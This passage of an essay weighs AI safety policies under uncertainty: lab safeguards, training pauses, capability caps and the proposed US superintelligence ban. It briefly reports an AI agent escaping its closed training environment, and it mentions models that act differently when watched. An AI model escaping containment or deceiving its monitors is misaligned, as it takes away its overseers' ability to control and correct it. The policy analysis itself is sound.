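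The resulting safeguards included refusing requests that might help someone make a biological weapon and sending suspicious ones to experts for review, OpenAI safety researcher Keren Gu told Fortune (2025). OpenAI later gave its GPT-5 reasoning model the same rating for the same reason. *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear and biological dangers, praised OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence and recommended the approach to other developers.

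Others doubted how much the rating meant. *ChatGPT Agent*, a critical post about the release, complained that OpenAI did not say whether it had put its "High" security controls in place, and that the standard was so vague that outsiders could hardly disprove a claim to have met it. The post added that OpenAI had said nothing about misalignment. That omission matters to anyone worried about loss of control, because filters that stop users from misusing a model do little to stop the model from acting against everyone's wishes.

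A voluntary rule also binds a company only as long as the company chooses to keep it. In its original 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to define the fourth level of protection by the time it reached the third. It later revised the policy, and when it released Opus 4 it had not publicly defined that level, although it said the model did not need it. Both companies also judged their own models, and each responded to doubt by releasing its model with safeguards rather than holding it back. Narayanan and Kapoor would add that openly available models soon catch up with the best closed ones, so these safeguards may protect the public for only a few months. That delay is still useful if defenders take advantage of it.

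### Pauses, and the problem of pausing alone

Holding back development hurts a company more than adding filters does. OpenAI has held back development twice in 2026. In August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. From 20 September to 1 October, it stopped training and testing its most capable models because an AI agent had escaped the closed environment where it was being trained. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the company as saying that it did this "at a real competitive cost".

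METR's measurements of AI progress give a rough idea of how far such a pause sets a company back. If the length of task that models can complete doubles about every four months, a company that pauses for 12 days falls about 7 percent behind a rival that does not. Its researchers can keep working on other things, so the real loss is probably smaller. In return, OpenAI could fix a known fault. According to its November report *Managing frontier AI risk*, it now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

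Someone can support a pause like that without believing that catastrophe is likely, if they think that the incident revealed a fault, that engineers could repair it in the time available, and that rivals would gain little in two weeks. The company could start again as soon as it was ready, so a mistaken pause would do limited harm. The Sanders press release said that companies had taken no meaningful steps to honour their promises to stop when safety required it. OpenAI's August pause, which had already been announced by then, answers part of that charge, though stopping for 12 days doesn't show that the company would stop for a year.

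Anthropic has gone somewhat further. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on 30 November for a "speed limit" on AI development. He said the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help improve later ones. On the same rough measure, a company that made no progress for six weeks would fall about 21 percent behind.

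Delays of that length are hard for one company to repeat. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes AI leaders who increasingly think a slowdown may be necessary but feel unable to slow down alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, all the players would prefer that everyone held back, but each does better by racing, whatever the others do. Uncertainty about AI's dangers does not remove that incentive by itself, because a company may believe there is a 10 percent risk of catastrophe and still conclude that its own restraint would hardly reduce it.

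As a smaller first step, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta asked the American government in July to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Similarly, the town by the river could buy land on higher ground. The purchase would have option value even if residents thought a flood unlikely, as long as it did not commit them to leaving. Cowen might object that a government with such tools would be tempted to use them, and anyone who shares that fear has less reason to support the proposal.

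His doubts about cooperation between countries are a larger obstacle, but uncertainty also weakens the case for racing. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* argues that no government can be confident of winning, because it does not know what its rivals can do, what they have stolen from it, or how new weapons would perform in battle. Even a clear lead could be dangerous, since a country that thought it was about to lose everything might resort to nuclear weapons. The essay recommends starting with joint work on ways to verify agreements, safety standards and defensive technology, which it calls "zero-regret options". That is a little too strong, because a government might regret revealing something about its own systems. But these steps require much less trust than an agreement to slow down, which is unlikely to last without some way to verify compliance.

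The AI Futures Project wants a far longer delay, until 2040. Axios reports that the group would slow research, force companies to be more open, and spread power over AI across more companies and countries. Supporters of the plan have to believe that rivals will accept slower progress for over a decade and that researchers will use the time well. If both are true, a modest probability of catastrophe is enough to justify the plan, but otherwise even a high probability may not be.

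### Limits on capability

On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may surpass people. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve, but a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. They want limits even if alignment succeeds, because "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). They say OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control.

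The proposal depends on measuring how capable a model is. OpenAI suggests perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ to the n words that actually come next, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A model that gives each of those words a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. Better models score lower. OpenAI has published its own scores.

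Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's scores and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A limit on perplexity would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at carrying out tasks without making it better at predicting text. A limit on the computing power used in training might do no better. Kaplan wrote that Anthropic had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that were the most capable of their time, so a limit set at that level would have missed them.

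Altman and Brockman say that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. This test is more useful than a perplexity score because it concerns the danger directly, but it brings back the problem of models that behave differently when they think someone is watching. Altman and Brockman do not say where the limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

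Uncertainty supports a cap more readily than a ban, because people keep the benefits of every system below the limit and can raise the limit later. Someone can support a cap without thinking that superintelligence would probably be disastrous, if they think that danger grows as AI moves further beyond human understanding and that losing control would be hard to reverse. They must also expect nearly every leading developer to comply, because if only the most careful companies observed the cap, the most careless ones would take the lead. Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably ask what evidence supports any particular limit. Altman and Brockman, who still think it imperative to build smarter AI, have not yet answered that question.

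### A ban until somebody proves safety

The October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports going ahead. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, organised the statement. The Center for AI Safety counted more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and politicians from the left and right. Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* cites the organisers' polling, in which 64 percent agreed with the statement and 5 percent supported the status quo. The poll is relevant to whether the public would accept superintelligence, but it is not evidence of how dangerous superintelligence would be.

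The condition about scientific consensus sets a burden of proof like the one in the Wingspread Statement. Anthropic also required safety to be shown, but when it could not show this, it added filters and security controls. Under the ban, failing to show safety would mean giving up everything superintelligence might have provided. The signatories can reply that the ban would leave existing AI tools alone, and that these could still help cure diseases and solve other problems.

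In the earlier choice between proceeding and delaying, proceeding led to a loss of 1,000 if AI was dangerous and a gain of 100 if it was benign. A permanent ban that everyone obeyed would be worth 0 in either case, so it would be better than proceeding if the chance of danger exceeded about 9 percent. The threshold for delay was lower, at 3.8 percent, because delay gave up only part of the gain. If the catastrophe were ten times as bad, the threshold for the ban would fall to about 1 percent.

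If there is a 50 percent chance that a rival ignores the ban, the rival's AI is 1.5 times as likely to be dangerous, and everyone shares in the results, the threshold for a ban rises from 9 to about 18 percent. If the chance of such a rival reaches two in three, the ban is never worthwhile, however dangerous AI is, because it no longer reduces the chance of catastrophe. More generally, a ban lowers the risk only if the chance that someone else builds the system, multiplied by how many times as likely their version is to be dangerous, is less than one. Supporters of a ban therefore need to be confident that it can be enforced, as well as doubtful that AI is safe.

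They also need a way for the ban to end. A government can repeal a law, but scientists may never reach a consensus about the safety of a system that nobody is allowed to build. Irving's pause faces the same difficulty, and in both cases mathematics and scaled-down experiments might settle enough of the question. Someone who doubts that they could should treat the proposed ban as permanent when weighing its drawbacks.

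In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to make such a prohibition US law. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal agency had set safety rules. People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty". The United States would also seek international agreements to prevent superintelligence elsewhere, which the sponsors evidently see as necessary for the ban to work. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that advanced systems would need federal approval before release, and that the bill was unlikely to pass Congress.

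Two of the bill's supporters from AI companies gave different reasons. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, said the most likely outcome of the current path was an existential catastrophe. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Anyone who shares Scholz's forecast has a strong case for a ban. Cerón Uribe's argument from uncertainty can support the temporary pause fairly easily, but it supports a permanent ban only if the bad outcome is severe enough, or likely enough, to outweigh the good one.

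The bill's wording widens that gap. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, objects that the bill would also outlaw systems with any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. One listed trait is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The sponsors say that today's models can automate research, so by their description the bill would ban products that companies already sell. Its criminal penalties would cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. "Could lead to" is a much lower standard than "will probably lead to". It would be reasonable for a safeguard that imposed little burden, but this bill carries prison sentences and would take away tools that people now use.

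Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" that would only stop AI systems from improving themselves unchecked until people have better control of the situation. He thinks some Republicans might support it. The larger bill never defines recursive self-improvement, so a narrower one would have to specify how much human involvement is enough. But the narrower bill would restrict the companies that create the danger and leave most existing uses of AI alone. Even Narayanan, who opposes general restrictions on AI development, sees a case for regulating a fully closed loop of self-improvement.
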